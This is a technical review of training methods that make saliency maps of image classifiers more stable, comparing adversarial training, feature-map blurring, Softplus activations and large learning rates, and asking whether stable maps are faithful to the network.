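In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) strengthen the case for a link between adversarial training and sparse saliency maps. They study two-layer ReLU networks trained with weight decay and a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual form for some loss functions. As the numbers of neurons and training images grow and the perturbation budget shrinks at a suitable rate, training approaches a classifier with the lowest possible loss. Among all such classifiers, this one minimises the average sum of absolute derivatives plus a weight-based measure of complexity.

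When Lunk and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, small attack budgets left accuracy close to that of ordinary training but made the gradients much smaller and sparser. The results hardly varied across five training runs, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet behaved in the same way. When the attack was limited by the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, sparsity did not increase. They did not measure how much the maps change when the image does.

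### Blurring the intermediate feature maps

In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues combined adversarial training with a small block that blurs the network's intermediate results. They begin with a bound for a single unit, f = σ(w·x), whose gradient is σ′(w·x)w. When the image moves from x to x′, the slope σ′ changes by at most the largest second derivative of σ times the change in w·x. The change in w·x is at most ‖w‖ × ‖x′ − x‖, so

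‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|σ″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖.

For Softplus with β = 5, a weight vector of length 2 and a step of length 0.1, the limit is 1.25 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.5. For Integrated Gradients with baseline x₀, the corresponding limit is

(max|σ′| × ‖w‖ + ½ max|σ″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x − x₀‖) × ‖x′ − x‖.

The first term remains even without curvature, because Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged derivatives by the pixel values.

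This bound doesn't cover ReLU, and we can learn little from it about normalised maps, because a single unit's map can only brighten or dim as a whole. The bound is a reason to look for smoother networks, but Bhusal and colleagues do not derive the blurring block from it.

The block processes a convolutional layer's output grids, called feature maps or channels, in three steps:

1. A fixed 3 by 3 filter blurs each channel separately.
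2. A 1 by 1 convolution mixes the blurred channels, using weights learned in training.
3. The block adds the mixture to the original, unblurred channels.

The idea is that sharp local fluctuations in the feature maps cause fluctuations in the gradient, and that blurring dampens both. The last step preserves detail that the network may need to classify the image.

The block makes smoothing easy to learn but doesn't enforce it, because the original channels pass through unchanged and the amount of smoothing depends on the learned weights. Suppose there is one channel and the filter averages each 3 by 3 window. A uniform area of 1s keeps its full strength, while a checkerboard of +1 and −1 shrinks to one ninth. If the 1 by 1 convolution multiplies the blurred channel by 1, the block turns the uniform area into 2 and the checkerboard into 1.11, so fine detail becomes weaker relative to broad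 structure. With a weight of 0, nothing changes. With a weight of −1, the block sharpens the channel, since the uniform area disappears and the checkerboard stays at 0.89.

### Accuracy and stability

Bhusal and colleagues used a small two-layer CNN for Fashion-MNIST, a WideResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for ImageNette. They trained each network in three ways and placed the block after the first convolutional or residual block. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary test images, then on images attacked with PGD.

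| Dataset | Natural training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% / 9.5% | 79.9% / 67.7% | 80.3% / 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% / 4.8% | 80.5% / 54.3% | 80.8% / 53.9% |
| ImageNette | 96.3% / 1.6% | 70.8% / 12.2% | 66.6% / 13.5% |

Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by about 10 points on the first two datasets and by 25.5 points on ImageNette. Smoothing made almost no difference on the first two, but reduced accuracy on ImageNette by another 4.2 points.

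The explanation maps were tested by adding Gaussian noise that left the prediction unchanged, then measuring SSIM, the window-by-window similarity between the maps before and after. Natural training gave the lowest SSIM on all three datasets. Adversarial training raised it, and smoothing raised it further, mostly at moderate and high noise. Smoothing improved SSIM most on ImageNette.

A high SSIM can also come from sparsity, because two mostly blank maps agree wherever both are blank. Gong and colleagues found that an artificially sparsified map had a high SSIM even though its most important pixels had moved. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the Gradient explanation's Gini index from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, so some of the SSIM gain on those two datasets may reflect sparser maps. Sparsity is a less likely explanation on ImageNette,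 where the index rose only from 0.51 to 0.53, and to 0.54 with smoothing.

The results were different for Relative Output Stability (ROS), which compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores (lower is better).

| Map and dataset | Natural | Adversarial | With Gaussian filter | With mean filter | With median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 | 12.16 | 10.01 |
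| Gradient, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.59 | 2.54 |
| Gradient, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 | 2.52 | 2.55 |
| Integrated Gradients, Fashion-MNIST | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 | 10.18 | 11.94 |
| Integrated Gradients, CIFAR-10 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.16 | 4.60 | 4.13 |
| Integrated Gradients, ImageNette | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.59 | 5.03 | 5.08 |

Adversarial training worsened ROS in every row. The Gaussian filter, which Bhusal and colleagues use in their main experiments, reversed about two thirds of that worsening for gradients on Fashion-MNIST and almost none of it on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training with the filter gave better ROS than natural training only for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, and that result is doubtful because the paper's main results give 4.36 for the same network instead of 4.16.

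The worse ROS after adversarial training doesn't necessarily mean the maps became less stable. A sparse map has many pixels close to zero, where ROS magnifies small changes. ROS also rises when the class scores are less responsive.

### Where to blur, and with which filter

On CIFAR-10, Bhusal and colleagues tested the smoothing block at three positions in the network. Compared with natural training, ROS for gradients was 0.21 higher with the smoothing block after the first residual block, 0.23 higher after the second and 0.24 higher after the third. They conclude that early smoothing works best. But adversarial training without smoothing raised ROS by 0.22, so the best position improved it by only 0.01, and the later two made it slightly worse. Sparsity was nearly the same in all three positions.

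The filter comparison gives an idea of how meaningful such differences are. Bhusal and colleagues set the Gaussian's standard deviation from the image size, at about 5 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 34 for ImageNette. A 3 by 3 filter covers only the centre of such a wide curve, so its corner weights are 96% of the centre weight for CIFAR-10 and 99.9% for ImageNette, which makes it practically a mean filter.

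The Gaussian and mean filters are practically identical, so their results should differ only by chance between training runs. They gave 2.77 and 2.52 for gradients on ImageNette, and 8.56 and 10.18 for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST. Both gaps are more than twice the improvement credited to Gaussian smoothing in the same row. The improvement for gradients on Fashion-MNIST is better supported, because it is 1.35 and the two filters differ by only 0.39. Several training runs for each setting would show whether the smaller improvements are real.

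The median filter replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, so it behaves differently from the Gaussian filter. On Fashion-MNIST it gave the best ROS for gradients and the worst for Integrated Gradients. Bhusal and colleagues prefer the Gaussian filter for its balanced results, and suggest that local smoothing matters more than the choice of filter.

### How 65 people rated the maps

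Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate Gradient explanations for 20 Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Participants saw each image with the maps from all three networks, in random order and without being told which network produced which. They rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether, based on the map, they trusted the classification.

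| Average rating | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When participants saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's, and 15% chose the natural network's. Some described the natural maps as too noisy and the adversarial ones as sharper but incomplete.

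Most of the increase came from adversarial training. Smoothing added 0.34 to sufficiency but just 0.06 to trust, on a scale where individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1. Bhusal and colleagues report both differences as highly significant, but a statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter.

A trust rating measures how convincing a map looks. The participants could not see which pixels the network had used, and the study included no deliberately wrong maps to test whether they would notice. Their average trust was a full point higher for adversarially trained networks than for naturally trained ones, even though the adversarially trained networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on both datasets. To learn whether a map is correct, a researcher has to experiment on the network, for instance by removing the pixels the map marks as important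 and checking whether the prediction changes.

There is also a mathematical reason why maps from robust networks look convincing. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, consider a two-class linear classifier with the score w·x. The distance from an image to the decision boundary is

|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ × |cos(angle between the image and the map)|.

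For an image of a given length, the prediction is hardest to change when the map looks like the image. Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with gradient-norm penalties of different strengths and found that the more robust networks had maps more similar to their images. The link was weaker for less linear networks. In the linear case, this resemblance follows from robustness alone, though a person may take it as a sign that the network has recognised the object.

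Training can also aim directly for agreement with people. Gong and colleagues adapted their attack so that a bird classifier's maps moved towards the places where experts had looked. The overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the classifier's maps and the top 5% in the experts' rose from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. Once training rewards this agreement, it is no longer independent evidence that the network reasons as the experts do. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier methods that a very stable map can still point to a misleading region.

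### Choosing the attack budget

The perturbation budget, ε, matters more than any other setting. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.10 changed the effect on accuracy from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 10.2 points. Over the same range, the Gini index rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, so the smallest budget produced more than half of the increase in sparsity.

The same per-pixel budget allows a much larger overall perturbation in a larger image, so a budget that is mild for CIFAR-10 may not be mild for ImageNette. Bhusal and colleagues used a budget of one intensity level out of 255 on ImageNette, which may partly explain why accuracy fell so far.

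It is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The network resisted only 12.2% of attacks despite losing a quarter of its accuracy, and other groups have avoided such losses on the same ten classes. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured 78% accuracy with adversarial training, no lower than without it. Their average worst-case score was 0.21, about a third of the ordinary network's. The ImageNette result of Bhusal and colleagues may therefore reflect their training settings more than adversarial training itself.

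Their ε of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 is also puzzling. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is about 25 pixel levels, three times the 8 levels that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used in their attacks. The WideResNet still withstood 54.3% of attacks, compared with 43.7% for the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the earlier work. It is a larger network, but a different pixel scale seems a more likely cause, so this ε is as risky to copy as CURE's step size.

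A sensible approach is to start with a small budget and raise it only while the maps become steadier on held-out images and ordinary accuracy holds. A large fall in accuracy is the main warning sign, because the steadier maps then describe a worse classifier and can't explain the decisions of the more accurate network it replaced. The effect on explanations also needs to be tested separately outside image classification. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), adversarial training on images often produces features that make sense to people, but on other kinds of data it can make explanations less faithful.

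## Accuracy, stability and training time compared

The results so far come from different networks, images and tests, so it is hard to rank the methods. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared seven training choices under one protocol in a study released in May 2026 and presented at the ICML machine-learning conference. One of the seven was their own proposal, to raise the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. In the main experiment, this gave almost the highest accuracy and very stable maps with no extra training time, but the networks it was compared with were poorly tuned.

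### Seven versions of a ResNet-50

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on ImageNette. The baseline used ReLU, no penalty and a learning rate of 0.005. Two versions used Softplus with β = 1, one from the start of training and the other only after training. A fourth version penalised the gradient norm, which they call explicit curvature regularisation although it penalises slope. A fifth added the loss on adversarially perturbed images to the ordinary loss.

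The sixth version used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which perturbs the weights much as adversarial training perturbs the image. At each update, SAM first searches for the small change to the weights that raises the loss most, then calculates the gradient at the changed weights and applies it to the original ones. This steers training towards flat regions, where nearby weights have a similar loss. The last version was the baseline with its learning rate raised a hundredfold, to 0.5.

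Training stopped when the loss on the training images reached a set threshold. This is a useful control because the maps here explain the log-probability, whose gradient changes direction more slowly when the class scores are smaller. A network that only shrank its scores would be less confident and would not reach the threshold.

| Training | Accuracy | Worst-case change in the map | Work per update |
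|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77 ± 3% | 0.61 ± 0.54 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Softplus during training | 75 ± 5% | 0.10 ± 0.21 | Same as baseline |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10 ± 0% | 0.00 ± 0.01 | Same as baseline |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 84 ± 3% | 0.11 ± 0.31 | About 4 times the baseline's time |
| Adversarial training | 78 ± 2% | 0.21 ± 0.29 | 2 forward and 2 backward passes |
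| SAM | 79 ± 4% | 0.30 ± 0.54 | 2 forward and 2 backward passes |
| Large learning rate | 83 ± 2% | 0.10 ± 0.24 | Same as baseline |

The change in the map is the angle score, 2 sin(α/2), minus a small term for changes in the network's output. Without that term, 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 35 degrees and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The true angles are slightly larger, but the term's weight is only 0.0001, so a change of length 10 in the log-probabilities lowers the score by 0.001.

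Softplus during training, the gradient-norm penalty and the large learning rate are practically tied on stability. Each average comes from 500 images and has a standard error of about 0.01. The standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, which could be larger.

A low average also doesn't mean that every map is stable, because stability varies a lot between images. For example, an average of 0.10 with a spread of 0.24 would fit a network whose map turns by 90 degrees for 3% of the images and by 3 or 4 degrees for the rest.

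Replacing ReLU with Softplus after training ruined the ResNet-50's accuracy because its weights had adapted to ReLU. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues avoided this loss by using the original network for predictions and the Softplus version only for explanations. With this ResNet-50, however, the explanation map would then describe a network that does no better than guessing.

### How a large learning rate favours flat regions

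Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training rule, calculates the gradient of the loss on a small batch of images and updates the weights by

w ← w − η∇L,

where η is the learning rate. Suppose there is only one weight and the loss is L = hw²/2, a valley whose curvature is h. Its gradient is hw, so each update multiplies w by 1 − ηh. With h = 10 and η = 0.1, the weight reaches the bottom in one step. With η = 0.25, each step multiplies it by −1.5, so a weight of 1 becomes −1.5 and then 2.25, moving farther from the bottom every time.

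Training can therefore settle only in valleys with a curvature below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. That limit is 400 for a learning rate of 0.005 and 4 for a rate of 0.5. Researchers describe training close to the limit as being at the edge of stability. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) also concludes, from a different kind of analysis, that gradient descent with large learning rates moves towards flatter regions.

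This is curvature with respect to the weights, whereas the stability of a map depends on curvature with respect to the pixels. The two are connected because the first layer multiplies weights by pixels. In a fully connected network, let W be the first layer's weights, x the image and d the derivatives of a class score with respect to the layer's weighted sums. The derivative for the weight that connects pixel j to neuron i is dᵢxⱼ, so the gradient for all these weights has length ‖d‖ × ‖x‖. The gradient for the pixels is Wᵀd, which has length at most ‖W‖ × ‖d‖. Therefore

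‖gradient for the pixels‖ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖) × ‖gradient for the first layer's weights‖.

If the image has length 100 and the weights have norm 5, the pixel gradient is at most a twentieth as long as the weight gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues use an inequality that combines such terms from all the layers into a single factor, c. They pair it with an earlier result for squared loss, in which SGD close to a minimum keeps the total curvature with respect to the weights at or below 2/η. Together, the two results give

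largest input curvature ≤ 2/(cη).

A higher learning rate lowers this limit but doesn't guarantee lower curvature. If c = 1, the limits are 400 for the small rate and 4 for the large one, but the actual curvatures could be 1 and 3, which would make the network with the large rate more curved. The proof assumes that the gap between the limit and the actual curvature shrinks as the rate rises. The gap also shrinks in this example, from 399 to 1, so that assumption isn't enough to establish the conclusion. Mehrpanah and colleagues do describe the result as a trend in expectation, not as a rule for any two trained networks.

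The limit also covers only the softmax term of the loss Hessian, so in a ReLU network it doesn't restrict how much the gradient of a class score can jump when a ReLU switches on or off.

### What the argument assumes

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| SGD with a constant learning rate, close to a minimum | Early or unstable training, and optimisers such as Adam that adapt the step for each weight |
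| A loss that has second derivatives with respect to the weights and pixels | The kinks of ReLU and max-pooling |
| A factor c that does not fall as the learning rate rises | Networks in which a higher rate enlarges the weights, or the layers' sensitivity to the image, enough to lower c |
| A network that is almost certain of its prediction | Images on which it hesitates between classes |

Their main experiments don't meet the first assumption, because the learning rate decayed and training stopped at a loss threshold. To test whether this matters, they trained a three-layer fully connected network on MNIST with several learning rates. Higher rates gave steadier maps long before training had converged. c also rose with the learning rate, which supports the third assumption. This is useful evidence, but the network is far smaller than a ResNet-50 and has no convolutions.

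Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that explaining the log-probability satisfies the second assumption, but in a ReLU network it does so only inside each linear region.

Raising the learning rate for ResNet-50 until training diverged made the explanation maps more stable at first, then less stable at the highest rates. The learning rate therefore needs tuning like any other constraint.

### Why some constraints raised accuracy

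The large learning rate improved accuracy by 6 points and the gradient-norm penalty by 7. In the CIFAR-100 comparison by Srinivas and colleagues, the same kind of penalty left accuracy about the same. The difference is probably due to the baseline. *Imagenette* (Howard, 2019), the page that introduces the dataset, lists best results for networks trained from random weights of about 87% after five passes through the data and 95% after 200. Repeated runs differ by about one point. These results come from a different network and training recipe, but the baseline's 77% looks very low beside them. Even the best network in this comparison, at 84%, is below the five-pass result.

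Several choices lowered the baseline's accuracy. Mehrpanah and colleagues picked a low learning rate because some of the other methods diverged at higher ones, and they used no weight decay. Stopping at a loss threshold may also have ended training early. Under these conditions, almost anything that discourages a network from memorising its training images could raise accuracy, even if it has little to do with explanations. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* cites earlier work in which small learning rates led to memorisation and large ones to better results on new images.

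The gain in accuracy may therefore come mostly from ordinary tuning. Someone who has already tuned the learning rate for accuracy may have most of the stability benefit and gain little by raising the rate further. A fairer baseline would have used a well-tuned rate and moderate weight decay. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that weight decay affected curvature much less than the learning rate did, but the published comparison doesn't show how weight decay would have changed the accuracy gap.

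The comparison is also a weak test of adversarial training. The attack budget for the ResNet-50 was 0.0001. Even if that refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, no pixel could change by more than about 0.03 of a level on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The perturbed image is almost identical to the original, so adding its loss to the ordinary loss roughly doubles the loss and therefore the size of every step, just as doubling the learning rate would. By Mehrpanah and colleagues' argument, this alone could make the maps steadier, so the fall from 0.61 to 0.21 may have little to do with the perturbations.

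The small budget probably resulted from how they chose the settings. They tried a range of values for each method and favoured those with higher accuracy on the validation images, which they also used to report accuracy. This can make the reported accuracies slightly too high, and it favours weak constraints over stronger ones that might have made the maps more stable.

### Random noise and smaller images

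The appendices report the same test with random noise on ImageNette and with worst-case perturbations on two datasets of smaller images. STL-10 has ten classes, 96 by 96 pixel images and relatively little training data. The table gives average scores for the Gradient explanation.

| Training | ImageNette, worst case | ImageNette, random noise | CIFAR-10, worst case | STL-10, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
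| Network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
| Baseline | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Softplus during training | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Softplus swapped in | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| SAM | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Large learning rate | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

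On ImageNette, four of the seven networks had higher scores under random noise than under the worst-case search. A worst-case search should find at least as large a change as random noise of the same length, so either the noise was stronger than the attack or the search missed more damaging perturbations.

The search may well have been too weak. It took only 10 steps of size 0.01, whereas the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues took 300 steps. If 0.01 is the length of a step, the search could cover at most a tenth of the distance allowed. In the ReLU networks, nothing guided it towards the kinks, which random noise can cross by chance. The network with Softplus swapped in had a perfect score under the search but scored 0.13 under noise, so the perfect score may partly reflect a failed search.

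Under random noise, the methods differ much less. The baseline's map turned by about 13 degrees, compared with about 9 degrees for the large learning rate, Softplus during training, the gradient-norm penalty and SAM. That is an improvement of about a third, whereas the improvement is sixfold when measured by the worst-case scores. The spread also grew from 0.03 for the baseline to 0.15 for the large learning rate. Since scores can't fall meaningfully below zero, a spread that wide around an average of 0.15 means some images scored above the baseline's average.

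The worst-case perturbations were also very faint. They had a length of at most 1, measured after each colour channel had been rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. An ImageNette image has 150,528 values, so a perturbation of length 1 changes a typical value by about 0.0026 standard deviations, or roughly a sixth of one level on the 0–255 scale. The baseline's maps were so unstable that even this small change turned them by 35 degrees. Because the perturbations were so faint, the better networks' scores are little evidence of how stable their maps would be under stronger ones.

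The gradient-norm penalty and SAM made the maps less stable on CIFAR-10. With the penalty, the average turn rose from about 20 degrees to 33. These two results depart from the ImageNette pattern, which Mehrpanah and colleagues say the smaller datasets generally follow. The penalty had the same strength on both datasets, and the right strength may depend on the image size and the network. The accuracy table covers only ImageNette, so it is difficult to say more.

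Training with Softplus was the most consistent method. Excluding the swapped-in version, it had the lowest worst-case score on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and tied for the lowest on ImageNette. The large learning rate also made the Gradient explanation steadier on all three datasets, but it made some other maps less steady on CIFAR-10, where the score rose from 0.11 to 0.14 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.06 to 0.13 for DeepLIFT.

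The benefit of a large learning rate also doesn't carry over fully to vision transformers, which use attention to exchange information between image patches. A uniformly high rate made their training unstable, so the final layer needed one-tenth the rate of the other layers. The Gradient explanation's score then fell from 0.11 to 0.07 on ImageNette. Maps made from the attention values did not benefit, and three of the five kinds that Mehrpanah and colleagues tested became much less stable.

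### Choosing a method

In their conference slides, Mehrpanah and colleagues group the methods by whether they change the loss, the architecture or the optimisation. The table below uses the same grouping and adds methods from the earlier sections, including the low-curvature layers of Srinivas and colleagues and the smoothing block of Bhusal and colleagues. Training times are relative to ordinary training, and they are approximate because they come from different networks and hardware.

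A sensible order is to tune the learning rate and weight decay for accuracy first, since every network needs this tuning. Softplus is worth trying next because it adds almost no training time. The slower methods are worth testing only if the maps on held-out images are still too unstable.

| Method | What it changes | Training time | Settings to tune | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large learning rate | Optimisation | Unchanged | Learning rate | Training diverges, or maps become less stable again |
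| Weight decay | Optimisation | Almost unchanged | λ | Accuracy falls, or maps resist noise but not an attack |
| SAM | Optimisation | About 2 times | Size of the weight change | Maps improve under noise but not under an attack |
| Softplus during training | Architecture | Almost unchanged | β | Accuracy falls if β is too small, and maps hardly improve if it is too large |
| Low-curvature layers | Architecture and loss | About 1.6 times | Penalties on β and on the batch normalisation caps | Curvature is no lower than with plain Softplus |
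| Gradient-norm penalty | Loss | About 3 to 4 times | λ, for each pixel scale | The slope falls on training images, but normalised maps on new images are no steadier |
| CURE | Loss | About 5 times | Penalty strength and step size | Accuracy falls, or the penalty shrinks while normalised maps still turn |
| ROLL | Loss | About 2 times with pixel sampling, on MNIST | λ and C | Linear regions remain too small to cover realistic changes |
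| Interval training | Loss | About 4 extra forward passes per update | ε and α | Accuracy falls, or the derivative ranges are too wide to certify anything |
| Adversarial training | Loss, through perturbed images | About 2 to 5 times | Attack budget and number of steps | Accuracy falls sharply, or the budget is too small to have an effect |
| Adversarial training with smoothing | Loss and architecture | Slightly more than adversarial training | Attack budget, filter and position of the block | Accuracy falls further, or gains are no larger than the variation between runs |

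## Whether a stable explanation is a faithful one

The comparisons so far measure the network's accuracy and how little its maps change. Neither shows whether the maps are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the network uses. A map can be stable without being faithful, and low curvature rules out only some of the ways this can happen.

### A blank map is perfectly stable

A program that returned the same grey square for every image would have a perfect stability score. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, acknowledge this about their own measure, max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the map within a given distance of the image. They therefore pair it with infidelity, which tests how well a map predicts the effect of a large change to the image. For a map Φ and a random change I, such as the contents of a square of pixels,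 it is

infidelity = average of (I·Φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])².

Subtracting I from the image blacks out the square. The expression in square brackets is the resulting fall in the score, and I·Φ is the fall that the map predicts. A blank map predicts a fall of zero, so its infidelity is the average squared change in the score. Dividing another map's infidelity by that average gives the share of the change that the map fails to predict.

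The table gives this share for the two-unit network f = σ(x1) + σ(x2) at the point (0.1, −0.1). Each percentage covers two tests, one that lowers the first pixel and one that raises the second by the same step.

| Map | Step of 0.02 | Step of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, gradient (1, 0) | 0% | 100% |
| ReLU, averaged map (0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0% |
| Softplus with β = 1, gradient (0.525, 0.475) | almost 0% | 0.25% |
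| Blank map | 100% | 100% |

The ReLU network's gradient predicts the effect of the small step exactly, but for the large step it is no better than a blank map, because each pixel crosses a kink. Averaging the gradients on the two sides of the kinks predicts the large step well but the small one poorly. Only the low-curvature network's gradient predicts both steps well.

Lowering the curvature tightens the limits on both infidelity and max-sensitivity, whereas a blank map improves only the stability score. If the Hessian's norm is at most L between x and x − I, the gradient's prediction is wrong by at most ½L‖I‖², so its infidelity is at most ¼L² times the average of ‖I‖⁴. Yeh and colleagues derive a slightly looser version of this limit and point out that the same L limits max-sensitivity to Lr within a distance r. The limit on infidelity is of little practical use for large patches, because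 ‖I‖⁴ is then very large.

### How far smoothing helps

SmoothGrad is the best-known way to stabilise a saliency map without retraining the network. It adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients. On MNIST, Yeh and colleagues increased the radius of the noise from 0.1 to 2.0. Max-sensitivity fell as the radius grew, while infidelity first fell and then gradually rose. Averaging over a small radius removes fluctuations that are too local to matter when a large patch of the image is removed. As the radius grows, the average includes gradients from images that look nothing like the original, and the map approaches a constant.

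The benefit also depended on the dataset. At a radius of 0.2, SmoothGrad lowered the infidelity of the Gradient explanation on MNIST from 4.12 to 1.84 and its max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23. For Gradient×Input on CIFAR-10, infidelity fell only from 15.99 to 13.94, and max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15. On ImageNet, max-sensitivity halved, but infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24.

Changing the network gave larger improvements. Adversarial training of an MNIST network lowered the max-sensitivity of Gradient×Input from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. The other seven kinds of map in the comparison also improved on both scores.

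It is uncertain how much of this is a real gain in faithfulness. Halving all of a network's scores cuts infidelity to a quarter without making any map more faithful. The infidelity of all eight maps fell by similar factors, between 5 and 9, which would also happen if the robust network's score changed less when pixels disappeared. Comparing each map with a blank one would have settled the question. Similarly, part of the fall in the stability figures may come from shorter gradients. Yeh and colleagues say they scale every map to length 1, but two such maps can't be more than 2 apart, so a value of 2.32 suggests that they skipped the scaling here.

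Another experiment tested whether people could tell from the maps what a network relied on. Each image had a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network used only the picture and another used only the caption. Sixteen people guessed from the maps which half had mattered, giving 32 guesses for each kind of map.

| Map | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
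| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Map fitted to minimise infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so the first three maps were of no use for this task, even though SmoothGrad had lowered the infidelity by almost a third. The fitted map had an advantage because Yeh and colleagues fitted it to the effect of removing each half of the image, which is exactly what people had to guess.

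### Smoothing the map or changing the network

Smoothing the map without changing the network can also hide a real change in the network's sensitivities from the user, because an unstable map may be correct, as Ghorbani and colleagues point out.

SmoothGrad averages a network's gradients over noisy copies of an image, which gives the gradient of the network's average score over those copies. A SmoothGrad map is therefore the exact Gradient explanation of a different function, the averaged score. Similarly, the 2019 β-smoothing method of Dombrowski and colleagues gives the exact Gradient explanation of a Softplus copy of the ReLU network.

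For a single unit, SmoothGrad and β-smoothing can give the same result. With noise added to its input x, a ReLU has slope 1 if the noise exceeds −x and slope 0 otherwise, so its average slope is the probability that the noise exceeds −x. If the noise follows a logistic distribution with scale 1/β, that probability is 1/(1 + exp(−βx)), which is the slope of Softplus. β-smoothing needs one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy of the input.

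In the two-unit ReLU network, smoothing with β = 1 turns the map (1, 0) into (0.525, 0.475). A user would conclude that both pixels matter about equally, but the second pixel has no effect on the ReLU network's score until it rises by more than 0.1. If the same network is trained with Softplus instead, (0.525, 0.475) is its actual gradient, and a small change to the second pixel changes the score.

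The strongest argument for limiting non-linearity during training is that the explanation map matches the network, as long as the constrained network is the one in use.

Smoothing after training can also make the explanation match the model if the smoothed function makes the predictions too. For SmoothGrad, this means averaging the scores over noisy copies of the input, an option Yeh and colleagues mention, but every prediction then takes many forward passes. For β-smoothing, it means predicting with the Softplus copy of the network. In the ResNet-50 comparison, this kind of swap reduced accuracy to 10%.

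### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, give the mismatch between the two functions a name and a measure. If f is the network and f̃ is the function whose gradient the map shows, the explanation gap is

∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

over the data. The Gradient explanation has a gap of zero by definition, because f̃ is f itself.

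For most other methods, no explicit formula for f̃ is known, so the gap is estimated from how grainy the maps are. A Fourier transform splits a map into patterns of different fineness, from broad patches to pixel-by-pixel speckle. The map's expected frequency is the average fineness of these patterns, weighted by their strength. The estimated gap is the difference between the expected frequency of a method's map and that of the plain gradient.

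They trained a five-layer CNN on ImageNette, once with ReLU and once with Softplus at β = 0.9. They control frequency only through the smooth activation and add no penalty to the loss. The values below are averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000. Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from the feature maps of a late convolutional layer.

| Explanation map | ReLU, expected frequency | ReLU, gap | Softplus, expected frequency | Softplus, gap |
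|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

Training with Softplus almost halved the graininess of the plain gradient, which still explained the network's own function. SmoothGrad removed only about a quarter of the graininess from the ReLU network's maps, and did so by explaining a different function. It removed almost none from the Softplus network's maps.

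The two networks were not very good classifiers, because Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at 60% validation accuracy to compare networks with similar performance. When they removed this cap and trained for about 200 passes through the training data, the smoother networks were less accurate. They also left out batch normalisation, which made the gradients considerably grainier in a separate test. A pretrained ResNet-50 showed a much smaller gap for SmoothGrad on ImageNet, with expected frequency falling only from 0.263 to 0.247.

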